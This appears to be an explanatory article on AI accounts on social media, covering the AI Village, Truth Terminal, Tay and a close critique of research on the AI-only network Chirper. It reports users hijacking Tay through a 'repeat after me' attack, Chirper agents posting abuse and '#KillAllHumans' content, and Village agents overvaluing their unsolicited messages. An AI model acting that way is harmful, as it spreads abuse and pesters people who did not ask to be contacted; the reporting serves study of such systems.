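# AI accounts on public social media before 2026, and what they foretold about agent-only forums

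## What an AI account is and how much of it a human controls

An AI account is a social media account where a language model writes the posts. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text. The definition applies regardless of who set up the account, who decides when it posts, or whether a person reads each post before it goes out. These arrangements vary widely between accounts, and anyone who wants to learn about a model from its posts has to know them first.

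AI accounts drew wide attention in early 2026 through Moltbook and other agent-only forums, where AI agents post and humans may only read. An agent is, roughly, a language model that can act as well as write. Models had already been posting in public for years. Chirper, a social network of AI characters, opened in April 2023. Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter), promoted a joke cryptocurrency in 2024. In 2025 the nonprofit AI Digest began the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents posted online and raised money for charity.

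The idea of an agent-only forum is at least as old as Chirper. In an early profile, *SOCIAL MEDIA FOR AI BOTS*, Chirper co-founder Stephan Minos described it as "a social network where only AI could post". That rule covers only posting, and humans still have to write the characters, pay for the model and keep the server running.

### How a model comes to post

A language model cannot post anything on its own. It takes in text, called a prompt, and returns more text. Ordinary software around the model does everything else, including the posting.

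Binksmith describes one such set-up in *How the AI Village works*. A program on the Village's server builds a prompt from a description of the situation and the available tools, written by AI Digest's staff; the agent's own earlier notes; and the latest events, including chat messages and the agent's most recent actions. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool and how to use it, such as typing a given text or clicking at given coordinates. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot, adds it to a new prompt and sends that to the model. Sending a tweet this way takes many small steps, from opening the site to clicking the button.

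An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop like this, with tools and some memory, so that it can take actions one after another. Programmers argued over the word for years. Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He does not list memory separately because the loop already supplies short-term memory by including the earlier steps in each prompt. The builder has to add long-term memory, which an account needs if it runs for months.

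The reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After every 40 actions, the AI Village's software prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and a new session starts from those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them, and some information gets lost. Binksmith mentions agents that drop the fact that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes a loss that is harder to spot, in which the agent keeps a conclusion but drops the doubts about it. So a bad note may be the whole reason an AI account falls silent or confidently states something false.

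Some AI accounts have much simpler tools than a computer with a web browser. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) explains that Chirper's software repeatedly prompts each AI character to choose from a list of actions, including posting, replying, liking, following and searching the web. Chirper characters can't send email because it isn't on the list, so the fact that they don't send any isn't evidence of restraint.

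Finally, the software needs an account to post from and a password or access key to use it. AI Digest gives each new agent in the Village a Google account, and some agents have used theirs to join Twitter and the newsletter site Substack. An AI account's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, holds its passwords and money, and can switch it off. Platforms can also shut an account down. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that Reddit suspended one of the agents for being a bot during the Village's first month.

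### Scripts, chosen drafts and unattended agents

Automated accounts are older than language models. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) found that most social bots of the time ran on hard-coded scripts. These bots either posted messages their authors had written in advance or copied other users' messages in a predictable way, and they could not hold a conversation. Anyone who had read a bot's script could predict more or less everything it would post.

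With a language model, the operator no longer knows in advance what the text will be, so many operators generate a batch of drafts and post the good ones. In a 2020 passage that Willison quotes, the programmer Max Woolf judged 5–10% of the comic tweets he generated with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to be usable. With a newer model the share was 30–40%. At those rates, a person reads ten to twenty GPT-2 drafts for each one worth posting, or about three from the newer model. Followers see only the drafts that are posted, so an account run this way can look a good deal funnier than the model behind it, or more devoted to a single subject.

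Andy Ayrey, who created the famous AI account Truth Terminal, wrote in July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the account as having "limited autonomy" to post. Both descriptions could be fair, so the word "autonomous" is not a reliable guide to how much of an account a human controls.

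"Partly automated" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the reverse arrangement. *Social Bots* (2017) describes hybrid bots whose software built up followers and managed the account while humans wrote the posts. These bots got past BotOrNot, a detection tool of the time.

An agent posts unattended when nobody checks its drafts. A single account can send some messages unattended and others only with approval. AI Village agents work for hours with little input from staff, but they must now ask permission before they contact a stranger or post on a website meant for people. AI Digest introduced the rule after noticing that agents often overestimated how valuable their messages would be to recipients. Agents don't need permission to reply to people who wrote to them first, so those replies are still unattended.

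Researchers have used the term "cyborg" for an account that mixes human and automated work. Gorwa and Guilbeault trace the term back to 2010 and point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg or how much human help makes a bot one.

### Five questions about human control

Gorwa and Guilbeault ask how a bot works, what it can do and what people use it for, instead of looking for a single definition. For AI accounts, the human share of the work needs a finer breakdown, and five questions cover most of it.

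1. Who wrote the persona or the goal? On Chirper a user writes a self-description for the character and then watches, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). Hashemi and Macy describe the characters as interacting without human interference, which is true of the interaction. But only 4,805 of the 32,000 characters in their data lacked such a description. If a character posts about cats because its description mentions cats, that is a finding about the user.

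2. Who triggered each post? It may have been a timer, a stranger's message, a person pressing a button, or a step in the agent's own loop. Fifty posts a day is a fact about the timer if a timer set them off.

3. Who chose among the drafts? If a person did, the rejected drafts are part of the evidence, and operators seldom publish them.

4. Who held the account and the money? Willison argues that a human can take responsibility for a decision and an AI agent cannot, so this question identifies who has to answer for a post. It also bears on motive. A person who owns a token that an AI account is promoting gains when the promotion works.

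5. Who could talk to the agent while it ran? A model receives a stranger's message as text, in the same prompt as its operator's instructions, and may act on either. From April to August 2025 any viewer could write in the AI Village's group chat. Some viewers got stuck agents moving again, some sent them on random errands and a few trolled them. Binksmith writes that closing the chat made the staff confident that the agents' strategies were their own, and then scales this back to "probably", because the agents still browse the web and receive email.

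The answers can change partway through a case, as they did when the chat closed. A post from the AI Village in May 2025 and one from October 2025 are therefore different kinds of evidence, even if the same model wrote both.

### Two precursors: Tay and r/SubSimulatorGPT2

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It ran on older machine-learning software than the accounts of the 2020s. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts that engineers trained it on public data and material by professional comedians, and intended it to learn more language from the people it talked to. Within hours, users of the message board 4chan were urging each other to flood it with racist and misogynistic messages. Many used a "repeat after me" function to make Tay post their words, though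 it also produced offensive lines that nobody had dictated. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability it had overlooked despite filters and stress tests. Microsoft wrote the persona and held the account, but strangers triggered the replies and supplied much of the wording. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online, and it repeated one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, Fortune (2016) reported.

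r/SubSimulatorGPT2 was a subreddit, that is, a forum within Reddit, where only bots posted. The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* names its creator as a user called disumbrationist, whose introductory post, *What is this?*, explains the method. The creator collected up to about 500,000 comments from each of many subreddits (the list eventually reached 130) and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. A script then picked a subreddit, had its model write an opening post, and fed that post back to the models to get comments and replies. A new thread appeared every 20 to 30 minutes. Humans had a sister forum for discussion and a request to stay out of this one. The press had noticed by 5 June 2019, when Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) appeared, although the article credits neural networks to an older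 forum, r/SubredditSimulator, whose bots strung words together with simple statistics. To a visitor, r/SubSimulatorGPT2 must have looked much like an agent-only forum. It had no agents, though. The script made every choice except the wording, and a model writing a reply saw only the opening post and the comment above it, so no bot could remember an earlier thread or hold a grudge from one.

### The main cases and the records they left

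- April 2023, Chirper. The record is a crawl, an automated copy of a site's public posts; Hashemi and Macy's covers 7 million posts up to May 2024. A crawl can show patterns across thousands of accounts, such as who follows whom, but very little of what the people behind them did.
- From 2023, experiments. Some researchers built closed networks of language models, and others placed undisclosed AI accounts among human users. An experiment can show what causes what, because the researcher changes one thing and compares, though only within the setting the researcher chose.
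- June 2024, Truth Terminal. The record is a timeline of posts, which can show what the account posted before and after each outside event, and cannot show the drafts that its creator turned down.
- April 2025, the AI Village. The record is a set of public session logs, about 60 hours of them for the first month alone. Logs can show the steps between an instruction and a post, if anyone reads that far; many readers will rely on AI-written summaries, which AI Digest labels as possibly inaccurate.
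- Early 2026, Moltbook. Its posts are public, so outsiders can crawl it as they crawled Chirper, with the same blind spot about operators.

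## How Chirper worked and what its network looked like

Chirper opened on 23 April 2023 as a close imitation of Twitter. People took part by creating an AI account and leaving it to run on its own, according to Boing Boing's *chirper is a social network for artificial intelligences* (2023), published in launch week. The co-founders, Stephan Minos and Alex Taylor, allowed each person up to ten agents. By early June the site had more than 45,000 agents, according to *SOCIAL MEDIA FOR AI BOTS*.

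### From a description to a post

A creator wrote a short description of a persona, such as a rabbit enthusiast or someone who wanted to conquer the world, and a model generated a name, picture, bio, age, gender, character traits and backstory. The backstories that Hashemi and Macy collected average 192 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a paragraph.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based partly on details from the company. In the first month most agents ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Chirper's software kept each agent's background, past posts and past actions in a database. Whenever it activated an agent, it fetched the most relevant entries, put them into a prompt and told the model to act as the character. The model could then write a post, search the web, list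 posts that mentioned the agent, search Chirper for a word or two, look up trending posts on a topic, or list recent posts from the accounts the agent followed.

The software then built the agent's feed from a pool of up to 50 posts, with at most ten from each of five sources: the agent's own search, posts that mentioned it, accounts it followed, popular posts and random posts. It drew 20 posts from the pool and had the model choose one to three of them. For each one, the model had to like or dislike the post, follow or unfollow its author, or mention the author in a new post. The prompt that He and colleagues quote for this step has no option to do nothing.

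These rules would have shaped the network even if the models had chosen at random. A new agent that had not searched for anything or followed anyone had a pool of exactly 20 posts, so its first feed was half popular posts and half random ones. An agent that searched for cats got cat posts in its feed, and could follow the people-pleasing cat accounts that posted them even if it had no general preference for accounts like itself.

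### What creators could still do

The founders told *SOCIAL MEDIA FOR AI BOTS* that the AI alone decided what to post, whom to interact with and what to say. On the podcast Behind The Bots, Minos said they got decisions from the agents this way: "We just ask them." He called this "our claim to autonomy". This is a fair account of the loop, but it omits the creators, who did more than write a description and watch.

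Some unknown share of the comments on Chirper had a human trigger. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, introduce the agents as posting and interacting without human intervention. But when they try to explain why abusive posts drew slightly more comments than others, they mention a feature that let creators direct their agents to comment on specific posts. He and colleagues report that during the first month people could only observe, so the feature may have been added later. Hashemi and Macy's phrase "without any human interference", which they apply to a whole year of data, is therefore too strong.

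Creators also edited their agents. Taylor told Behind The Bots that users did this about twice as often as they made new ones. The most active users came back every day to adjust a description and delete posts they didn't like. If a creator deletes posts that are out of character, the agent will seem to match its description more closely than the model's full output did, and a later copy of the site will contain only the posts the creator kept.

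People also influenced Chirper through their likes, which the founders used to judge which models wrote entertaining posts. The founders took a like from an agent's own creator as a sign that the model had portrayed the character well. If people's likes also counted towards a post's popularity, they affected what other agents read.

### Three sets of data

Chirper gave He and colleagues a record of which agents followed, liked, disliked or mentioned which others during the site's first 28 days. (Hashemi and Macy describe the study as covering 24 days, but the published version has 28.) The record contains 33,299 agents and 312,969 of these engagements.

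Zhu and colleagues crawled the site themselves, starting with 41,689 agents from Chirper's "explore" pages and tracing follows and comments until they had 65,856 agents, 1.49 million posts and 6.30 million comments. There were more than four comments for every post, as one might expect from software that made agents react to something in their feed. By day 28, He and colleagues already had half as many agents as Zhu and colleagues collected, so much of the site's growth seems to have come in its first weeks.

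For a human comparison, Zhu and colleagues used Mastodon, a Twitter-like network of independently run servers. They collected 16.1 million public posts made in 2024 on its largest server, mastodon.social. They report over 117,000 users behind those posts in the abstract but 177,355 in the description of the data. One figure is probably a typo, since they differ by one digit, but any per-user rate depends on which is right.

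Hashemi and Macy collected 7 million posts, all in English, through the site's own data interface and with the founders' consent. Zhu and colleagues' crawl covered twice as many agents but found only 5.4 million English posts and comments combined. Posts that creators deleted and pages that the crawler missed could explain part of the gap. Hashemi and Macy's restriction to English also matters, because about three in ten of the posts and comments in the crawl are in other languages, mostly Japanese and Chinese.

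None of the three analyses accounts for which model wrote a given post or when a creator rewrote an agent's description. Both omissions matter when explaining why agents changed over time.

### The shape of the follow network

On Chirper, as on Twitter, an account can follow another without being followed back. A group of accounts is strongly connected if a chain of follows leads from each member to every other. The largest such group on Chirper contained 76.42% of the agents, while the largest on Mastodon contained 26.23% of the users. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Chirper was broadly connected and Mastodon was fragmented.

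Some of that difference probably comes from how the data was collected. The crawler found more than a third of the Chirper agents through a link, so those agents were certain to have at least one tie. The Mastodon users were included because they had posted publicly, whether or not anybody followed them, and many of the people they knew may have been on other servers. The random posts in every Chirper feed would also have helped connect the network by giving each agent a chance to follow somebody far outside its usual circle.

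An account's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among its contacts that are also connected to each other. The average was 0.0954 on Chirper and 0.1492 on Mastodon, so Chirper had fewer tight circles of mutual acquaintances. Hashemi and Macy compared Chirper with Facebook and Twitter instead, and found clustering below Facebook's but within Twitter's range, which makes Chirper look less unusual. They also found that 42.8% of follows were mutual, much as in human networks.

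Zhu and colleagues then tested how much each network depended on its most central accounts. They ranked accounts by PageRank, which gives an account a higher score when other high-scoring accounts link to it, and deleted the top 5%. Mastodon's clustering fell from 0.1492 to 0.0010. Chirper's fell only to 0.0598, and was still 0.0515 after they deleted the top 20%. Mastodon's close-knit groups formed around prominent accounts, while Chirper's mostly remained after those accounts were removed. This is perhaps the clearest structural contrast between the two sites, and a difference in the number of isolated accounts wouldn't easily produce it.

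An account's degree is its number of connections. In human social networks, most people have few connections and a few have very many, a pattern known as a heavy tail. Hashemi and Macy found a heavy tail on Chirper too, but with a bump where far more agents than expected had between 10 and 25 connections. They checked for removed users, platform rules and programmed bots, found nothing unusual about these agents, and conjectured that language models follow accounts differently from people. Earlier researchers had attributed similar bumps on Facebook and Twitter to bots, and finding one on Chirper, where every account is automated, may support that explanation.

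The menu could be responsible instead. Every agent had the same options and feed size, so agents that the software activated about equally often might well end up with similar numbers of follows. Someone would have to run the same models with a different menu to tell whether the models' habits or the menu caused this.

Hashemi and Macy also report that Chirper shows no clear "small-world" pattern, but their reasoning is hard to follow. By their own definition, a small world has tight clusters and only a few steps between any two accounts. The average distance on Chirper was 3.00 steps, against 2.95 in a random network with the same degrees. Among agents that followed each other, it was 3.44 against 3.22. They treat this closeness to the random network as evidence against a small world, although short paths are one of the two requirements for one. The other is clustering well above the random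 level, and they give no random comparison for clustering.

A rough calculation suggests that Chirper might have a small-world structure. Its mutual network has 23,616 agents and 223,713 ties, about 19 per agent. If those ties were random, the clustering coefficient would be about 19 divided by 23,616, or 0.0008. Hubs would raise that number, perhaps by a lot, but the 0.095 that Zhu and colleagues measured on the follow network is more than a hundred times higher. The safer conclusion is that nobody has yet shown that Chirper lacks a small-world structure.

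### Did similar agents find each other?

Homophily is the tendency of similar accounts to connect. He et al. looked for it by sorting agents into communities, groups that engage more with each other than with outsiders, and checking what the members had in common. The full population had no communities after one week and three after two weeks. These three closely matched the agents' languages. On day 28 the match scored 0.78 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

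Agents sometimes engaged across languages, so the separation wasn't total. Homophily by language is the least surprising kind, because an agent that searches in Japanese will mostly find posts in Japanese.

Among English-language agents the effect was much weaker. Agents wrote posts slightly closer to their own community's average than to the average of all English agents. Pairs that engaged more often also posted more similar content, but the correlation between engagement and difference in content was never stronger than −0.024, which means the two shared at most about 0.06% of their variation. With so many pairs, even a correlation this small is statistically significant. The first author, James He, and his colleagues hope that groups of chatbots can stand in for human societies in research. He discloses that he co-founded a company that simulates consumers in this way.

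Hashemi and Macy have a different objection, to the use of likes, dislikes and comments as evidence of a tie. An agent with a backstory about cats is likely to react to posts about cats. If reactions define who belongs together, then cat accounts will land in the same group even if they have no tendency to form lasting connections, and the method will have built in part of the homophily it finds. (A dislike counts as a tie too, so two agents that kept disliking each other's posts would come out as close.)

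The objection is persuasive, though He and colleagues did count follows as engagements. Hashemi and Macy use follows alone, which only partly avoids the problem, because on Chirper "follow" was on the same menu as "like", under the same post, in a feed that drew on the agent's own searches.

To measure how alike two agents were, Hashemi and Macy used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers. The model was trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They averaged the lists for each agent's posts, then compared the agents' averages using cosine similarity.

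Suppose each agent had only two numbers, one for cats and one for football. Agent A is (4, 3), B is (3, 4) and C is (0, 5). For A and B, the products of the matching numbers add up to 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Dividing this by the product of the two agents' lengths gives their similarity. An agent's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three agents, so the similarity of A and B is 24/25 = 0.96. For A and C it is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5)/25 = 0.60. If A follows B but not C, A is 0.96/0.60 = 1.6 times as similar to the account it follows as to the one it doesn't.

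On Chirper, agents were on average 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to randomly chosen outsiders. For follows, the ratio was 1.91. Hashemi and Macy write that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but their appendix shows that the figure is a ratio of average similarities, like the 1.6 above, and not a probability. The ratio also doesn't show how similar the agents were, since average similarities of 0.80 and 0.42 would give about 1.91, and so would 0.08 and 0.042.

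They present the 1.91 as similarity at the moment of connection, which would show that agents chose accounts that were already like them. The printed formula doesn't quite support this, because it covers all the accounts an agent follows at a given date, including ones it followed long before, and it represents an agent by the average of its posts with no cut-off date. If that average included posts from after the follow, some of the similarity may have developed later.

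The evidence on political sorting is more mixed. Hashemi and Macy identified 1,988 agents with a clear political leaning, 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative. Ties between the two groups were about a third as common as expected by chance, a sharper divide than in the human network used for comparison. But assortativity, another standard measure of how much similar accounts connect with each other, was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 for humans.

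They also report much higher polarisation on Chirper, 0.78 against 0.33 to 0.42. The score is 0 when an account's connections split evenly between the camps and 1 when they all lie on one side. But 84% of these agents were liberal, so an agent that followed them at random would score around 0.69 without any political preference. Most of the polarisation measured on Chirper may therefore be due to how few conservative agents there were.

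### Did connected agents grow more alike?

If two connected accounts resemble each other, either they were similar to begin with or one has influenced the other. Hashemi and Macy tried to distinguish these by tracking how similarity changed with the age of a connection. Initial similarity should be present on the first day, so any later rise must have another source. They found that similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold over a year. It grew in the same way among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so shared themes in the backstories can't fully explain the rise.

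Hashemi and Macy also found that agents' posts resembled their backstories somewhat in the first days and then less and less, although the software reserved space for the backstory in every prompt. They take this as a sign that social life on the site changed the agents. Some of the drift could also have come from creators editing the backstories, if an agent's later posts followed the new version and the comparison used the old one.

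Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the sixfold rise must have started from 0.17 or below. Agents that had just connected were hardly alike, which makes the homophily in the previous section look modest in absolute terms.

The accounts an agent followed almost certainly influenced what it wrote, because their posts went into its feed, the feed went into its prompt, and a model's output depends on its prompt. It is harder to tell how much of the sixfold rise came from this influence, because several other factors would also contribute to a rise.

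One explanation is that agents running on the same model share default subjects and turns of phrase. As a character's original description influences its posts less, they may drift towards those defaults, and two agents drifting this way will converge even if neither has read the other's posts. Agents with no backstory would drift at least as readily, so the 4,805 don't rule out this explanation.

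Chirper also changed its models during the year. In the first month, its agents ran mostly on GPT-3.5. By the time of the Behind The Bots interview, when the site had about 70,000 agents, it was using several open models, including Mistral and a version of Yi 34B called Dolphin. Taylor said the software sent each agent to whichever model had spare capacity and then tried to keep it there. Such a switch changes the style of thousands of accounts for reasons unrelated to whom they follow.

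The age of a connection doesn't protect against this. Hashemi and Macy's data run for about thirteen months, so any connection that lasted a year must date from the first weeks of the site, and its most recent posts must date from the spring of 2024. Whatever had changed across Chirper by that spring will show up at the far end of the curve, where it looks like the effect of long acquaintance. (Agents could also unfollow. If they tended to drop accounts unlike themselves, the connections that survived a year would be the more similar ones from the start.)

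Popular posts in the feed could reach everyone, and agents could ask for trending posts on a topic. Two connected agents that both picked up a subject from the same popular post would grow more alike because of how the site selected posts, without either influencing the other.

A comparison with unconnected agents would help greatly in identifying the cause. If unconnected pairs also became six times as similar over the same months, the cause was something common to the whole site. Hashemi and Macy's curve shows only connected pairs, but they also measured homophily by calculating, for each month, the ratio of similarity with followed accounts to similarity with unfollowed ones. The ratio averaged 1.91. If only connected agents had converged sixfold, it should have risen far higher in the later months and pulled up the average. Unconnected agents therefore probably converged too. This is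 only a hint, because it assumes that both calculations used posts from the same dates, and the printed formula doesn't specify the dates.

Hashemi and Macy also trained a model to predict an agent's attitude to humans and its political leaning from its backstory. Adding information about the accounts it was connected to raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, from 80.1 to 83.3 for attitudes to humans and from 64.2 to 69.2 for politics. Connections therefore carry some information that the backstory doesn't, but this would be true whether agents were influenced by their connections or connected with agents already like them (homophily). For attitudes to humans, the backstory alone also accounted for most of the model's score.

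Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal, and say it would take an experiment to establish the mechanism. On a site like Chirper, only the operator could have run one. The experiment would replace posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers for a random half of the agents, keep the model and everything else the same, and compare how fast each half converged with the accounts it followed.

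### From social network to simulated world

About nine months after launch, Chirper announced in *From AI Social Network to Simulated AI World* that it was moving away from its original idea. Product Hunt's *What is Chirper AI?* includes a later description of the product as "a world of AI characters that live, work and play".

The new plan centred on a feature called adventures. An agent would set off on a story, such as an eighth-century peasant's search for a way home from the present day. At each turning point, the model would propose several next steps, and the creator would choose one. If the creator didn't answer in time, probably within a day, the agent would choose for itself. What happened would then become a permanent part of the agent's memory.

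Taylor gave Behind The Bots two reasons for involving creators again. Left alone, the models ended their stories too easily. The peasant, for example, would find a time-travelling rock and be home. Users had also already shown, through their daily edits and deletions, that they wanted to steer their agents. Taylor said he and Minos still wanted as much autonomy as possible, but had "conceded the point" that creators needed a way to push their agents in the direction they intended.

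## What Chirper's agents posted and whether it could be detected

Chirper's agents posted mostly about everyday subjects, and in the first months their posts stayed close to what their creators had asked for. *Are you in a Masquerade?* compares the keywords in each post with those in the account's self-description. On Chirper, 58% of posts shared at least one keyword with the description, against 10% for human accounts on Twitter and 33% for older bots. The Chirper posts date from April to June 2023 and come from Masquerade-23, which was released as the first public dataset on how accounts run by language models behave. It covers 32,000 accounts and 2.4 million posts and actions.

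### AI rights and "kill all humans"

Hashemi and Macy used software that groups texts by meaning to sort a year of posts into 89 topics and the backstories into 46. Cats and AI were popular in both. They also measured how closely each post topic resembled the backstory topics. Everyday subjects matched well. Yellowstone Park, one of the most popular topics, matched less well, and they class it as a familiar subject that the agents made things up about. The weakest matches were "#AIRights", "#KillAllHumans" (which refers to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration") and simulation theory, in which agents wrote that they lived in a simulated world run by humans or a government.

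"#AIRights" involved 1,833 agents, or nearly 6% of those in the data, while "#KillAllHumans" involved 91, or about 0.3%. Hashemi and Macy point out that the first agent to use "#AIRights" had 71 followers and the first to use "#KillAllHumans" had nine, and suggest that this helped "#AIRights" spread and kept "#KillAllHumans" local. Two hashtags are too few to tell whether it did. Models may also be more likely to write about rights than about extermination.

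Hashemi and Macy call these subjects novel. Their comparison shows that the subjects didn't come from the backstories, but it doesn't show that the agents invented them. People had been arguing about robot rights and simulated worlds for decades, and "kill all humans" was a catchphrase of Bender, the robot in the cartoon *Futurama*. The internet text used to train the models contained a lot of this. Agents with no backstory also tended to post about AI, along with cats, food and music, so the models seem to write about AI by default. The ideas themselves more likely came from training text. The site could still have made them more prominent, since a popular post entered other agents' feeds and prompts.

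Both hashtags peaked around July 2023 and again around March 2024. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that Chirper switched between model variants around July 2023. The first peak may therefore be partly due to the change of model, and not only to agents taking up the idea from each other.

The agents were much less responsive to events outside the site. When the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in Russia on 24 June 2023, daily tweets tagged "#Russia" rose from about 0.5 million to nearly 3.5 million. On Chirper, where agents could search the web, the number of posts with that tag stayed at around 110 a day, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?*.

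Humans were the seventh most popular topic on Chirper. Much of the discussion was hostile, but there was also a "#SaveHumanity" hashtag, and posts about humans showed both more anger and more optimism than the average post. Hashemi and Macy had a model label each of these posts as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) towards humans, then averaged the labels for each agent. The averages clustered near +1 and −1, which they interpret as polarisation. However, they mention no minimum number of posts per agent, and an agent with only one post about humans can score only −1, 0 or +1, so some of the clustering may come from agents that rarely discussed humans.

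Posts demanding rights for AI also raise the question of whether the agents were aware of themselves. Luo (2023), in *Analyzing Character and Consciousness in AI-Generated Social Content*, tried to test this with ten agents and 100 trials per test. In one test, an agent wrote a text, then saw it beside another and picked the one it was more likely to have written. Agents chose correctly 98% of the time, but in the printed example the agent had written the text just one message earlier, so it only had to find the matching passage. Agents picked out their own conversations 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Luo asked them to improve their own replies, 5% of attempts met all five criteria. Luo leaves open whether the agents were conscious, and tests like these could hardly have settled it.

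### Personal details and invented mentions

Zhu and colleagues used a classifier to find posts that revealed any of 11 kinds of personal detail, such as health, job or location. The average agent did this in 42% of its posts, compared with 23% for the average human on Mastodon. Agents brought up health more often than humans did and hardly ever gave an age.

An agent's job and home town are fictional, so these posts may expose its creator's instructions rather than anybody's private life. Agents tended to reveal the kinds of detail that their descriptions specified, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that moderators could infer from posts what a creator wanted. Their statistical test shows that posts and descriptions are related, but not how accurately anyone could reconstruct a description.

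About 31% of the posts and comments on Chirper mentioned another account, compared with 3% on Mastodon. Chirper's software encouraged this, because mentioning the author was one of the few actions an agent could take right after reading a post.

Zhu and colleagues checked the 232,858 mentions of accounts that were missing from their dataset and found that 232,468 of them, or 99.83%, were of accounts that had no profile page. They write in their introduction that 99.83% of the mentions were "false and hallucinated", but that figure leaves out mentions of accounts in the dataset, which did exist. It therefore doesn't show that agents almost never mentioned a real account.

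The share of all mentions that were false must be far lower. The crawl contains about 7.78 million posts and comments, so 31% of them is about 2.4 million, each with at least one mention. If the 232,468 are individual mentions, they make up at most about 10% of the total. (If they are distinct account names, the share could be higher, since agents might have used the same false name many times.)

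"Hallucinated" may also be the wrong word for many of them. Zhu and colleagues inspected 100 and describe two common patterns. In one, a real username runs into the next word because Chinese, Japanese and Korean don't space words the way English does. In the other, the name is a long string of apparently random characters. Their example includes "u65e5" and "ff0c", the standard computer codes for a Chinese character meaning "day" and a Chinese comma, so it looks like ordinary text that software failed to decode. Both patterns seem to come from how text was formatted or processed, not from a model imagining an account.

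### How much abuse there was

Zhu and colleagues measured abuse with two automated tools, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, which score a text from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and threats. They counted a text as abusive if it scored above 0.5 in any of 12 categories. By this standard, 1.5% of posts and comments on Chirper were harassing, 1.3% were toxic (roughly, rude enough to drive people away), 0.8% contained profanity, 0.8% were violent and 0.6% were insulting. On Mastodon, 0.4% of posts by self-declared bots were harassing.

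Some abuse came from agents whose creators hadn't obviously asked for it. Of the 55,928 agents with descriptions that scored as harmless, 31% produced at least one abusive post or comment. This figure overstates the problem, because an agent that writes a lot has many chances to be flagged, including by mistake. The average agent in the crawl wrote about 118 posts and comments. If a classifier wrongly flagged only three in every thousand harmless texts, an agent with that many would have a 30% chance of being flagged at least once. Among flagged agents, an average of 4.87% of output was abusive, but an agent with 20 posts would reach 5% with a single abusive post.

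A description can also score as harmless and still lead to abuse. "A ruthless pirate captain" contains no abusive language, but a creator who wrote it would probably expect the agent to make threats. In 1,497 cases, the model turned a description that scored as harmless into an abusive backstory, most often a violent one, before the agent had interacted with anyone on the site.

The earlier Masquerade-23 data give a different picture. More than 97% of the content was non-toxic, much as in the later crawl, but more than 99% of accounts had never posted anything toxic. A few accounts were responsible for nearly all of it. Hashemi and Macy, who also used Perspective with a 0.5 threshold, found that 31% of agents had posted something toxic by May 2024 and that most toxic posts came from moderately toxic agents. (It is a coincidence that this figure matches Zhu and colleagues' 31%, which covers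 only agents with harmless descriptions.)

A longer period gives more agents time to post abuse, but the models had also changed. Chirper ran on ChatGPT during the months covered by Masquerade-23. When that study's researchers asked ChatGPT directly for racist posts, it refused, and they were puzzled to find such posts on the site. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) lists the models behind 10.4 million posts and comments. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of them, GPT-3.5 wrote 34.7%, and other open models wrote most of the rest. If some of the open models refused less often than OpenAI's, many more accounts could have posted abuse without any agent learning it from another. None of these analyses reports abuse separately for each model, which would be the obvious way to check.

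Zhu and colleagues also propose finding abusive agents by their position in the follow network. These agents had slightly more followers than others, followed fewer accounts and belonged to more loosely connected groups. A classifier using such features caught 83% of the agents whose output was at least 20% abusive, and 63% of the agents it flagged were abusive. Half the agents in the test set were abusive, but only 1,541 of the site's 45,415 active agents met that definition. A classifier with the same error rates would flag about 22,700 agents on the site, of which about 1,280, or one in 18, would be abusive.

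### Did abuse spread from agent to agent?

On average, 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under a non-abusive post. That ratio of 8.35 looks like strong contagion, although only 34,300 of the 207,045 abusive comments that Zhu and colleagues found, or 16.6%, were under abusive posts.

Both findings can be true because abusive posts were rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 comments are under abusive posts. At the rates above, about 5 of those 30 comments would be abusive, as would about 19 of the other 970. The rate is more than eight times higher under abusive posts, but about four in five abusive comments would be under other posts.

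This limits how much a site could gain by stopping contagion. If comments under abusive posts had been abusive only 2.0% of the time, the 34,300 would fall to roughly 4,100. The site would lose about 30,000 abusive comments, or 15% of the total. (This is approximate, since the published rates are averages over posts, not over comments.)

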